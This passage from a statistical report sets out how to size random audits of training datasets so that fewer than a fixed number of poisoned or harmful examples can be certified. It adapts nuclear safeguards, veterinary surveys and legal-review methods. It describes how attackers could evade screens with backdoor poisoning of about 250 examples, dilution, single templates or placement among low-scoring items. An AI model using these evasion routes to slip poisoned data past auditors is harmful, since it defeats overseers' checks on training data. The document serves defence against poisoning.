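The number of harmful items in the sample, *d*, follows a hypergeometric distribution. If the inspector recognises every harmful item, the chance of accepting the lot is the sum of P(*d*) from *d* = 0 to *d* = *c*, where *c* is the largest number of harmful items allowed in an accepted sample.

If the lot is much larger than the sample, removing a few items hardly changes the rest. Every item drawn is then harmful with a probability of about *p* = *D*/*N*, and the binomial distribution gives a good approximation:

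P(d) ≈ C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

With an acceptance number of zero, the chance of acceptance is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the example with ten items, this gives 0.8³ = 0.512, compared with the exact 0.467. The binomial approximation is always too high when *c* is zero, because each harmless item drawn leaves fewer harmless ones behind. A designer who uses it will therefore choose a slightly larger sample than necessary. In an animal-disease example in *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, the binomial calculation gives a sample of 332 and the finite-population one gives 313. The report recommends the larger number when the population size is unknown.

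### Why 299 clean items aren't enough

Suppose a company wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a dataset in which 1% or more of the items are harmful. If it accepts only when a sample of *n* items contains no harmful ones, *n* must be large enough that 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05. The smallest such sample is 299 items, which gives a 4.95% chance. The same calculation gives the number of test items needed to support a 99% detection rate.

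If reviewers read 299 random items from a dataset and find nothing harmful, they can rule out a harmful share of 1% or more at 95% confidence. This means that a dataset with that much harmful content would pass at most 5% of the time. The chance that an accepted dataset is less than 1% harmful may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad datasets people submit.

The calculation doesn't include the size of the dataset, so reading 299 items rules out a 1% share in a file of 100,000 or a corpus of a billion. This helps a company that cares about the share, but the table shows how little it protects against a fixed number of harmful items.

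| Harmful items in a million | Share | Chance that 299 random items include none |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 22.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 74.1% |
| 250 | 0.025% | 92.8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 97.1% |

With 250 harmful items in a million, the plan misses them about 93% of the time. In a file of 25,000, the same 250 items would make up 1%, and the plan would miss them only 5% of the time. Dilution therefore works against a share-based sampling plan much as it does against a share limit, even when reviewers make no mistakes.

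### Planning for a number of harmful items

The solution is to fix the number of harmful items that the screen has to catch and let the sample grow with the dataset. Suppose the company rejects the dataset if it finds a single harmful item in the sample, and the inspector recognises each one with probability *s*. If the dataset contains at least *D* harmful items, then:

β ≤ (1 − s·n/N)^D

The idea is that each harmful item has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample and a chance of *s* that the inspector then recognises it. It therefore escapes with probability 1 − *s*·*n*/*N*, and all *D* have to escape for the screen to fail. But the items aren't quite independent, because one item's place in the sample leaves less room for another, so the bound needs a proof:

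1. Start with an inspector who recognises everything. Random sampling leaves *N* − *n* items unread. The screen fails only if all *D* harmful items are among them.
2. The first harmful item is unread with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it is, the second is unread with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on for *D* factors. Each factor after the first is no larger than (*N* − *n*)/*N*, because taking one unread item away from both the top and the bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it smaller. The product is therefore at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*.
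3. Now let the inspector make mistakes. Imagine deciding in advance, separately for each harmful item, whether the inspector would recognise it. Each is recognisable with probability *s*. If exactly *k* are recognisable, the screen fails only when all *k* are unread, and by step 2 the chance of that is at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.
4. Average over the possible values of *k*. Each harmful item contributes a factor of 1 − *s* if it isn't recognisable and *s*(1 − *n*/*N*) if it is. These add up to 1 − *s*·*n*/*N*. With *D* independent items, the average is (1 − *s*·*n*/*N*)^*D*.
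5. Extra harmful items can only lower this number, so the bound also covers datasets with more than *D*.

Solving for *n* gives the sample size:

n ≥ (N/s) × (1 − β^(1/D))

The result should be rounded up. The table gives the fraction of the dataset that people must read for a miss probability of 5%.

| Harmful items to catch, *D* | *s* = 100% | *s* = 80% | *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 32.4% | Impossible |
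| 50 | 5.8% | 7.3% | 29.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 14.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

If 250 items in a million are harmful and reviewers recognize every harmful item they read, the company must sample 11,912 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% were harmful, 299 would be enough. At a minute per item, reading 11,912 items takes about 200 hours, or five weeks for one person. If only ten in the million are harmful, the sample rises to about 259,000 items, which is roughly two years of full-time work.

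For a 5% miss probability, the required sample size is *n* ≈ 3*N*/(*sD*), which gives 12,000 for the 250 items. In a sample of this size, the inspector recognises about three harmful items on average, and when the average is three, the chance of finding none is about 5%.

Dilution can't raise the chance that harmful items pass this screen, but it does add work. Doubling the dataset with benign items doubles the required sample. To screen for 250 harmful items in a corpus of a billion, the sample would have to be about 12 million items, which would take one person about a century of working time to read. Having people read the sample is practical for a fine-tuning file or a contractor's delivery, but not for a web corpus.

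The designer also has to choose *D* carefully, because the chance of a miss rises quickly when there are fewer than *D* harmful items. If *s* is right and the plan has a 5% chance of missing *D* items, its chance of missing *d* items is about 0.05^(*d*/*D*). With *D* = 250, the plan will miss 100 items about 30% of the time and ten items about 89% of the time. A cautious designer would therefore set *D* below the effective count.

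### When no sample is large enough

The formula gives a sample larger than the dataset whenever (1 − *s*)^*D* is greater than β. That expression is the chance that an inspector who reads every item still recognises none of the harmful ones.

If the detector has a 20% chance of catching each harmful item it inspects (*s* = 20%), the chance that it misses all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, even when the company inspects everything. No sample can bring that down to 5%. The company has to find a better detector, accept a higher miss probability, or promise to catch only larger groups. At this detection rate, the smallest group it could promise to catch has 14 harmful items, and it would have to inspect almost everything to do so.

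To have a 95% chance of catching a single harmful item, an inspector must recognize harmful items at least 95% of the time (*s* ≥ 95%), and even a perfect inspector would have to read 95% of the dataset. Sampling is therefore unsuitable for material so dangerous that one example matters.

### Nuclear inspectors also count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a formula like this for decades to check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons. A bomb takes a certain amount of material however large the stockpile is, so inspectors need to detect the loss of a fixed quantity, not a percentage of the stockpile.

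In its safeguards manual, IAEA (1982) calls this quantity the goal amount, *M*. If each container holds an amount *x*, someone has to empty *M*/*x* containers to obtain it. The agency then inspects this many of the *N* containers:

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

The formula is the same as the one for datasets when *s* is 1, with *M*/*x*, the number of falsified containers, in place of *D*. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 containers, and inspectors would need to check 470 for a 5% miss probability.

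The formula is a close approximation. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that an exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three items in every case relevant to safeguards. That reduction may matter when each item needs a laboratory analysis, but it makes no practical difference to someone reading 12,000 lines of text.

A diverter could also take material from several parts of a plant. Under the manual, inspectors divide the containers into groups, called strata, and calculate each stratum's sample size as if the whole goal amount might be missing from it. In one scenario, the diverter takes 600 kg from each of two strata and the remaining 300 kg from three others. For each of the first two strata, the inspectors have about a 30% chance of missing the theft, but their chance of missing it in all five is only 4.4%.

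This works because the miss probabilities multiply. If a stratum contains a third of the missing containers, its miss probability is about the cube root of β, so the probability of missing in all three such strata is about β. A company can sample each source in a dataset separately in the same way, provided it applies the formula to every source with the full *D* and fails the whole dataset if any sample contains a harmful item.

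The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the diverter chooses where to take material and the inspectors choose where to look. The inspectors' best strategy is almost the same as the simple formula, requiring a sample of 479 instead of 470 in the stratum with 12,000 containers. The formula is therefore close to the best plan even against a diverter who knows how it works but not which containers the inspectors will choose.

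The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists three commonly used levels of desired detection probability, 20%, 50% and 90%, all of which allow a miss probability above 5%. If 250 items in a million were harmful, a perfect inspector would need to sample about 890, 2,800 or 9,200 items to reach these levels. Even the lowest level would require about three times as many items as the 299-item plan, which has only a 7% chance of catching at least one of the 250.

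The glossary also distinguishes between selecting a defective item and identifying it as defective once selected. A sample size that gives a 90% chance of selecting a defective item can give a lower chance of detecting one, because the instrument may fail to identify it. A data screen's chance of detection can likewise be lower than calculated if its designer sets *s* to 1 without testing it.

### When harmful items aren't equally harmful

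The average amount per container is a good guide only if all containers hold about the same amount. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out that this is generally untrue to some extent. If some containers hold more than average, a diverter can reach the goal amount by emptying fewer containers, so *D* is lower than the average implies.

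Training examples vary too, and some in the PoisonForge experiments were about twice as effective as others. If an experiment needed 250 weak examples, 125 strong ones could have the same effect. A sampling plan with a 5% chance of missing the 250 would have about a 22% chance of missing the 125.

The IAEA manual also covers a diverter who takes a little material from each of many containers. A quick check, such as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right, might miss this, so the agency plans a second sample with more precise measurements. The second sample can be smaller because the diverter has to falsify more containers to obtain the same total.

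A dataset designer can repeat the calculation for each kind of harmful example, using the *D* and *s* for that kind. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs either 250 obvious examples, which inspectors recognise 95% of the time, or 1,000 subtle ones, which they recognise 20% of the time. Planning for the first attack requires a sample of 1.25% of the dataset, and planning for the second requires 1.5%, so the designer should have inspectors read at least 1.5%. Which kind requires the larger sample depends on both the number of examples and how often inspectors recognise them.

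### Disease surveys and imperfect tests

Veterinarians face a similar problem when a country wants to show that its herds are free of a disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, which is impossible in practice. Surveys instead show that if the disease were present above a certain level, the survey would probably have detected it.

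Early methods usually assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, considered these assumptions almost always wrong and derived an exact formula without them. They also published a simpler approximation and a computer program, FreeCalc.

Epidemiologists call the detection rate *s* the test's sensitivity. Its specificity is the chance that a healthy animal tests negative, which is 1 − φ in the notation for data screens. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* writes out Cameron and Baldock's formula for any number of positive tests. When every test is negative, it reduces to:

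P(no positives) = Σ P(y) × (1 − s)^y × (1 − φ)^(n − y)

The sum runs over *y*, the possible numbers of infected animals in the sample, and P(*y*) is the hypergeometric probability of *y*. For each *y*, the test has to miss every infected animal and raise no false alarm among the healthy ones. If φ is zero, the sum is the exact miss probability for a data screen that allows no harmful items, and it never exceeds the bound (1 − *s*·*n*/*N*)^*D*.

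The pooled-samples study gives the example of a dealer with 100 salamanders, three of them infected. With a perfect test, the dealer would have to test 63 to have at least a 95% chance of finding an infected one, while the simpler bound gives 64. If the test detected only 60% of infected animals, even testing all 100 wouldn't be enough, because it would miss all three 6.4% of the time.

False alarms make large samples difficult to use. A detector with a false positive rate φ of 0.1% will flag about 12 of 11,912 clean items. A rule that rejects a dataset on a single unconfirmed flag would reject practically every clean dataset of a million items. Animal health agencies address this problem by confirming positive results with further tests. But USDA APHIS, the US agency responsible for animal health, warns that a testing procedure with near-perfect specificity has lower sensitivity, so the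 sample size has to allow for the lower sensitivity.

Because nobody knows *s* exactly, a designer can start with a range of plausible values for a test's sensitivity and specificity instead of a single lower bound, as Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004) do in their Bayesian method. Software for these calculations is easy to find. Ausvet's *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)* is an online calculator for tests with perfect specificity. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2024) presents a newer algorithm for exact calculations with imperfect tests.

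Anyone who uses these tools for training data should check the inputs they require. Ausvet's calculator takes a "design prevalence", the share of infected animals that the survey should detect. A percentage is sensible for a disease that spreads to a predictable fraction of a herd, but someone who enters 1% for a dataset of a million items is designing a sample to detect 10,000 harmful items. To detect 250, they have to enter 0.025%, and to keep the target at 250 they have to lower the percentage whenever the dataset grows.

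### What the bound assumes

The proof depends on three assumptions: random selection, a fixed dataset and independent recognition errors.

Random selection means that every possible sample of *n* items is equally likely. Dodge and Romig describe this as thoroughly mixing numbered chips in a bowl and drawing some out. Reading the first 12,000 lines of a file isn't random selection, and a supplier could have put the harmful items anywhere in the file.

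Reading whole blocks of data is also risky. Suppose a dataset of a million items consists of 1,000 files with 1,000 items each, and all 250 harmful items are in one file. An inspector who chooses 12 files at random and reads them in full reads 12,000 items, slightly more than the formula requires. But the inspector has a 98.8% chance of missing the file with the harmful items, instead of 5%.

Veterinarians and plant inspectors face this problem because animals live in herds and pests gather in patches. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes how to correct for it by multiplying the sample size by a design effect. When surveyors take *b* animals from each group, the design effect is 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar animals in the same group are. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, an international plant-health standard,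 has a separate method for pests with a clustered distribution. A company with a dataset on a computer can more easily draw individual items at random from the whole dataset, so that the proof holds wherever the harmful items are.

The dataset also has to stay fixed. The company must draw the sample after the supplier has delivered everything, and then train on exactly that collection. If the supplier can add or replace items after learning which ones the inspectors chose, the calculation no longer applies. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets a similar condition for audits of items that a detector has passed. The auditor must fix the pool before seeing any labels.

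The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Step 3 of the proof treats the inspector's mistakes as independent, so an inspector who overlooks one harmful item is no more likely to overlook the next. This is unrealistic if an attacker makes all the harmful items from one template, because the inspector may then recognise either all of them or none.

Suppose there is a probability *s* that the inspector recognises the template. The miss probability is then:

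β = (1 − s) + s × P(no harmful items in the sample)

The first term doesn't depend on the sample size, so with an *s* of 80%, the miss probability can't fall below 20% even if the inspector reads the whole dataset.

The next table assumes that *s* is 80% and that 250 of the million items in the dataset are harmful. The sample is 1.5% of the dataset, the size the formula gives for a 5% miss probability. The table also assumes that the inspector recognises either all the items from a template or none of them, and that mistakes on different templates are independent.

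| How the 250 items are related | Chance of missing them all with the planned sample | Chance of missing them all after reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5.0% | Practically zero |
| Ten templates, 25 items each | 5.6% | Practically zero |
| Two templates, 125 items each | 10.4% | 4% |
| One template | 21.9% | 20% |

Some similarity among the harmful examples makes the bound only slightly wrong. If they come from ten templates, the inspector still has ten separate chances to recognise something. The bound fails badly when there are only one or two templates.

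The IAEA manual describes the same limit for measurements. Taking more measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, such as the error from a badly calibrated scale. An inspector who always overlooks a certain kind of poison also makes a systematic error, and reading more of the dataset won't fix it. A second inspector or detector that makes different mistakes would help much more.

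## How can a dataset screen with a known miss probability be built?

A screen can run an automated detector on the whole dataset and then have people read a random sample of the items it passed. The sample is needed because the detector will miss some harmful items, and its flags don't show how many. People can recognise some of the items it misses, though they can't read the whole dataset. If they find nothing harmful in a large enough sample, the company can rule out more than a chosen number of harmful items, with a known chance of being wrong.

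### The procedure

Suppose a contractor has delivered a million training examples. The company could screen them in six steps:

1. Decide which harm to prevent, and set *m*, the number of remaining harmful items that the screen has to rule out. It should be well below the effective count, so for a backdoor that took 250 poisoned examples in experiments, *m* might be 50.
2. Write down the detector's cut-off, the size of the audit, the acceptable miss probability, and what the company will do for each number of harmful items the auditors might find.
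3. Fix the dataset and run the detector on every item. In this example it flags 2,000.
4. Have people review the flagged items. If they confirm more than a preset number, or see signs of deliberate poisoning, reject the delivery. Otherwise remove the flagged items.
5. Draw a random sample from the unflagged pool, which now has 998,000 items, and have people read it.
6. Accept the pool, extend the audit or reject the delivery, as the written rule requires, and train only on the pool that passed.

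Removing all 2,000 flagged items, including the false flags, shrinks the dataset by only 0.2%. The company could instead keep the items that reviewers cleared. But the audit can catch a harmful item that a reviewer cleared by mistake only if the company returns the cleared items to the pool before drawing the sample.

### Why people have to read unflagged items

Reviewing only the flagged items would take much less work, but it can't show how many harmful items the detector missed. Martin Anthony and Kaveh Salehzadeh Nobari of the London School of Economics prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, published in July 2026. They study systems in which a filter selects items for people to review, such as possibly relevant documents in a lawsuit, and anything the filter misses is never reviewed.

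The proof considers a method that uses only people's verdicts on flagged items to set an upper limit on the number of harmful items in the unflagged pool. The limit must be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the data. The proof compares two datasets with the same flagged items, where the unflagged items are all harmless in the first and all harmful in the second. The method receives the same information in both cases, so it must give the same limits equally often. To be correct for the second dataset, it must give a limit of 998,000, the size of the unflagged pool, at least 95% of the time. It must then do the same for the first dataset, so the method is useless because its limit almost always just restates the size of the pool.

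A company can still estimate the misses from the detector's *s*, but only if the rate it measured on other data holds for this dataset. An audit of the unflagged pool doesn't depend on *s*.

Lawyers already check how much their document searches miss. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines "elusion" as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Courts have sanctioned parties that failed to meet their stated search targets.

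### How many items does an audit have to read?

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn an audit's result into an upper limit by working backwards. Suppose auditors read *n* of the *N*₀ items in the pool and find *k* harmful ones. For any possible total *M*, the hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of finding *k* or fewer. If that chance is below the miss probability β, the auditors can rule out *M*. The upper limit is the largest total that they can't rule out:

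M_U = the largest M for which P(k or fewer found, given M in the pool) ≥ β

If the auditors find nothing, this is almost the same as the sample-size formula for a whole dataset, with the pool in place of the dataset. To rule out *m* or more harmful items, they need:

n ≥ N₀ × (1 − β^(1/m))

A cleverer audit might seem able to manage with fewer. It could choose each item in light of what it had already found, for example, or use verdicts on all the flagged items as well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this can help only up to a point. Let α be the chance that the audit fails to clear a pool with nothing harmful in it. When the pool is clean, any valid audit must read at least this many unflagged items on average:

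(1 − α − β) × N₀/m

The proof again compares two datasets:

1. Run the audit on a clean pool. It reads *T* items and clears the pool with a probability of at least 1 − α.
2. Now replace *m* randomly chosen items in the pool with harmful ones and run the audit again, with the same random choices. If it doesn't read any of the replaced items, it sees exactly what it saw before, so it clears the pool, this time wrongly.
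3. Each item the audit reads has a chance of *m*/*N*₀ of being one of those replaced. The chance that it reads at least one of them is therefore no more than *m*/*N*₀ times the average of *T*.
4. The audit therefore wrongly clears the altered pool with a probability of at least 1 − α − (*m*/*N*₀) × (average *T*). A valid audit keeps this at or below β, and rearranging gives the result.

With 998,000 items, an *m* of 50, a β of 5% and an α of zero, the minimum number of items to read is about 19,000. The simple random audit needs about 58,000, roughly three times as many. A better design might close some of that gap, but any design must read on the order of *N*₀/*m* items.

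Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari discuss lawsuits, literature reviews and systems that retrieve passages for language models, not poisoned training data. Applying their theorems to harmful examples extends their work, but the mathematics still holds because "relevant" can stand for any fixed yes-or-no property of an item. The results don't depend on where the relevant items are in the dataset, so they hold even if an attacker chooses which items to poison, as long as the attacker can't predict the sample.

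Two of their assumptions are harder to meet. The first is that auditors never make mistakes, which isn't realistic for poison. The second is that each item is relevant or not by itself, whereas some poisoned examples are harmful only as part of a set. If auditors can't recognise such examples one at a time, no number of clean verdicts will rule them out.

### A worked audit

Auditors who never make mistakes must read a sample of 58,039 items from the pool of 998,000, and find nothing harmful, to rule out 50 or more harmful items at 95% confidence. At a minute per item, this would take one person about six months. Ruling out 250 or more takes only 11,888 items, or about five weeks. The lower limit requires almost five times as much reading because the sample size is nearly proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the limit (here 50 or 250).

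If the auditors recognise only 80% of the harmful items they read, the larger sample rises to 58,039/0.8, or about 72,500. This figure relies on the bound for imperfect inspectors, which assumes their mistakes are independent.

The limit rises quickly when auditors find harmful items. The table shows the largest number of harmful items the pool could have contained, at 95% confidence, including those found. It assumes that auditors recognise every harmful item they review.

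| Harmful items found | Limit after reading 58,039 | Limit after reading 11,888 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 249 |
| 1 | 79 | 396 |
| 2 | 106 | 526 |

Suppose the auditors read 58,039 items, about 6% of the pool, and find two harmful ones. The best estimate is that the pool contained around 34 harmful items, but they can't rule out as many as 106. Removing the two they found still leaves up to 104, so the company has failed to rule out 50, although it can truthfully report the limit of 106.

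If both items use the same odd phrase, the company can also search the whole pool for it, improve the detector and remove whatever turns up. It then needs a new random sample to certify the cleaned pool. Because the company used the original sample to improve the detector, it can't also use that sample to estimate how many harmful items the new detector misses.

A commonly used sample size can be far too small for rare items. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), legal reviewers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. But two percent of this pool is almost 20,000 items. Even if auditors found nothing in a sample of 2,399, they could conclude only that the pool contained fewer than about 1,250 missed items.

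### False alarms and rare targets

At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, auditors would flag about 12 benign items in the smaller audit and 58 in the larger one, so the limit of zero must apply only to flags that a second person has confirmed.

For a clean pool to pass the larger audit 95% of the time, the whole process can wrongly confirm no more than about one benign item in a million as harmful. A precise written definition of harm will help, since many disputed items will be borderline.

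A more serious problem is that people often miss things that are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in laboratory searches where 10% or fewer of the images contain one. If 50 items in the pool are harmful, an auditor will see about one harmful item in every 20,000. An auditor who catches 95% of harmful items in a test where half the items are harmful may do much worse in the real audit.

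The company can reduce this problem by secretly adding known harmful items to the auditors' queue. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students looking for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and showed them the answer afterwards. But with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Reading text differs from searching a picture, but it seems sensible to add examples of every kind of harm the audit is meant to find.

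The added items also let the company measure *s* under realistic conditions. If auditors catch at least 87 of 100, the company can claim with 95% confidence that *s* is at least 80%, provided the added items are representative and the mistakes are independent. It must remove the added items before training.

### Single, double and sequential plans

An audit strict enough to rule out 50 harmful items will often reject pools that contain far fewer. If a delivery contained 250 harmful items and the detector caught 95% of them, about 12 would remain. A random sample of 58,039 items would include at least one of those 12 about half the time, and the company would then reject a pool that was probably safe enough.

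The auditors could allow one confirmed item, but would then have to read about 91,200 items to keep the same protection. A double sampling plan, in which they take a second sample only if the first gives an unclear result, requires less reading on average. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares a single sample of 134 items from a lot of 1,000 with a double plan of up to two samples of 88. Both accept about 8% of lots that are 5% defective. For lots that are 1% defective, the double plan requires about 106 inspections on average and accepts slightly more lots than the single plan.

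In one possible double plan for the pool of 998,000, the auditors first read 62,225 items. They accept the pool if they find nothing harmful and reject it if they find two or more. If they find exactly one, they read another 48,140 and accept only if those are all clean. A pool with 50 harmful items has a 4% chance of passing at the first stage and a 1% chance of passing at the second, so the total is still 5%.

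The auditors can also read items one at a time, in random order, and stop as soon as the outcome is certain. The table compares the average number of items read, assuming the auditors make no mistakes. Every plan has a 5% chance of accepting a pool with 50 harmful items.

| Plan | Clean pool | 5 harmful items | 50 harmful items | Chance of accepting 5 harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, none allowed | 58,000 | 58,000 | 58,000 | 74% |
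| Single, one allowed | 91,200 | 91,200 | 91,200 | 93% |
| Double | 62,200 | 73,800 | 68,600 | 92% |
| Double, stopping at the second find | 62,200 | 72,000 | 37,500 | 92% |

The double plan accepts almost as many slightly contaminated pools as the single plan that allows one harmful item, and it requires much less reading. Stopping early mostly saves work on bad pools. The strictest single plan can also stop early, and would then reject a pool with 50 harmful items after an average of about 18,600 items had been read.

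None of this does much to reduce the number of items inspectors must read to accept a clean pool. In a sequential probability ratio test, inspectors update the odds between two hypotheses after each item and stop when the odds pass a preset limit. RAC, the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, gives an example in which inspectors can't accept a device until at least 20 units have passed. If the two hypotheses are that the pool has no harmful items and that it has 50, the test becomes the strictest single plan. Inspectors reject the pool if they find one harmful item, and they need 58,039 clean readings to accept it.

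The company has to choose its plan before the audit begins. Suppose it plans to read 58,039 items and accept the dataset only if all of them are clean. If it finds one that isn't, then decides to read another 58,039 and accept if those are clean, the miss probability rises from 5% to about 5.7%. Further unplanned extensions would raise it more.

Lewis and colleagues describe a similar problem in legal searches. After each batch, reviewers often re-estimate what share of the relevant documents they have found, and they stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. In a simple example with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, reviewers who stop this way have found only about 45% on average.

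Auditors who want to check the limit continuously can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid no matter when they stop sampling. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) derives such sequences for finite collections, and *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses related methods to audit the labels in a fixed dataset. The ordinary limits in the earlier table are valid only if the auditors fix the sample size in advance.

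### Using the detector's scores

A detector usually gives each item a score, so the company has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off flags more items, so it misses fewer but requires more review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a way to compare several cut-offs without making the audits stricter to allow for the extra tests. The company lists the cut-offs in advance and starts with the one that flags the most. If the remaining pool passes its audit, the company tests the next cut-off, continuing until one fails. It then uses the last cut-off that passed.

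This works because raising the cut-off never reduces the number of misses. The company can end up with a bad cut-off only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The company still has to pay for the extra audits, although it can use one random sample to test several cut-offs.

Auditors could also divide the unflagged pool into groups by score and read more of the highest-scoring items. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that fully automated moderation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of hate speech. But the detectors consistently ranked hateful posts near the top, even when no cut-off separated them cleanly from other posts.

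Reading more of the high-scoring items shouldn't replace the random sample from the rest of the pool. An attacker who knew that auditors were reading only 1% of the low-scoring items would try to put all 50 harmful examples there, and would then have about a 60% chance of getting them all past the audit. To keep the miss probability at 5% wherever the examples are, auditors have to read at least 5.8% of every group. Extra reading among the high scores can improve the chance of catching ordinary harmful content, but it doesn't reduce the minimum for the other groups.

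### Why the method doesn't scale to the web

When *m* is fixed, the audit has to grow in proportion to the pool, as a sample of a whole dataset does, because the same 50 harmful items become rarer. For a billion items, the audit would take about 58 million readings, or nearly 500 years of full-time work. Letting *m* grow with the dataset would keep the audit small, but the company would again be limiting the share of harmful items instead of their number.

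Reviewing the flags is also impossible at this scale. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to remove discussion of AI from a training corpus, and the filter flagged 9.3% of the data. At that rate, a billion documents would produce 93 million flags. The researchers simply replaced the flagged documents with others from the corpus, and their models performed about as well on standard benchmarks.

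*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares two ways of removing documents about dangerous biology. The first filter rejected every document with at least two blocked terms, while the second sent those documents to a classifier for review. The second filter discarded fewer harmless documents but missed more of the dangerous ones. The first reduced average general-knowledge scores by less than a percentage point, which suggests that discarding flagged web pages without review often does little harm to a model's general knowledge.

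The audit is harder to avoid, but the company could restrict it to the part of the corpus that an attacker could most easily have changed. If 10 million of the billion documents came from sites that anyone can edit, auditors could rule out 250 harmful items in that part by reading about 119,000 documents. This would be expensive but possible. The company would then have no certificate for the remaining 990 million documents and would have to rely on other evidence that their sources were trustworthy.

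### When can language models replace human auditors?

Language models can make much larger audits affordable. If a model could read an item for a tenth of a cent, 58 million readings would cost $58,000, and reading the whole billion would cost $1 million. At that price, some companies would do better to run the model on every item as a second detector. The remaining uncertainty would come mostly from what the model can't detect.

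The miss probability of an audit done by a model depends on the model's detection rate for harmful items that the first detector missed, which can be much lower than its overall rate. Suppose a model catches 95% of harmful items in a general test but only 40% of those that got past the detector. An audit of the 998,000-item pool planned with the 95% rate would cover about 61,100 items. If the pool contained 50 harmful items, the audit would have a 29% chance of missing all of them, not the planned 5%, even if the model's mistakes were independent of one another.

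Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this tendency is stronger among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In tests of 15 open models from five families, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that combining models from different families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the models' shared blind spot.

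A panel of models can give false confidence for the same reason. Three models that all label an item harmless may provide little more evidence than one if they share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared AI systems using the votes of several model judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared after the researchers accounted for shared errors.

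Researchers have developed formal tests of whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator and accepts it if it does well enough against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects where different people label different items. It recommends testing the model separately for each task and warns that the test can't detect mistakes that models and people share.

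Passing such a test isn't enough for a dataset audit, because a model could agree with people on thousands of harmless items and still miss most of the rare harmful ones. The company also needs to test the model on known harmful items, especially ones that the detector missed. Those items must be labeled correctly, because a test against faulty human labels measures agreement with the labelers rather than accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

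The best model also depends on the job. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the moderator with the lowest combined penalty for misses and false alarms changed with how common harmful content was and how heavily a miss was penalized. In an audit, a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time, while a miss can let a whole poisoned dataset through, so a low miss rate should usually come first.

A model can reasonably do most of the reading if its detection rate has been measured on the right kinds of items, it differs from the detector, and people confirm its flags. People should also read a random sample of the items it clears, since they may notice a kind of harm the tests didn't include.

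### What should the certificate say?

A certificate should give the number of harmful items that the audit ruled out, because a percentage can be misleading. A pool of 998,000 items could contain 99 harmful ones and still be "at least 99.99% clean". "No harmful content found" is worse, since it could describe an audit of ten items.

It also shouldn't claim that the detector caught nearly everything unless the audit supports this. Suppose reviewers confirmed 60 harmful items among the 2,000 flagged ones, and the audit showed that the detector missed at most 49 others. The detector might then have caught only 60 of 109 harmful items, or 55%.

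The confidence level has to account for uncertainty about *s*. If the company is 95% confident that *s* is at least 80%, and runs an audit with a 5% miss probability, the two risks can add up to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, it can allow 2.5% for each. The auditors then have to catch at least 89 of 100 added test items, and the audit grows from about 72,500 items to 88,725.

A certificate for the example might read:

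> We fixed this dataset of 998,000 items before drawing the audit sample. Auditors read 88,725 items chosen at random and confirmed none as harmful under the attached definition. At 95% confidence, this rules out 50 or more harmful items of the kinds we tested. The result assumes that auditors' mistakes are independent. They caught 89 of 100 known harmful items hidden in their work, which supports a detection rate of at least 80%. This was the first audit of this delivery. We did not test for examples that look harmless individually. Any change to the dataset invalidates this certificate.

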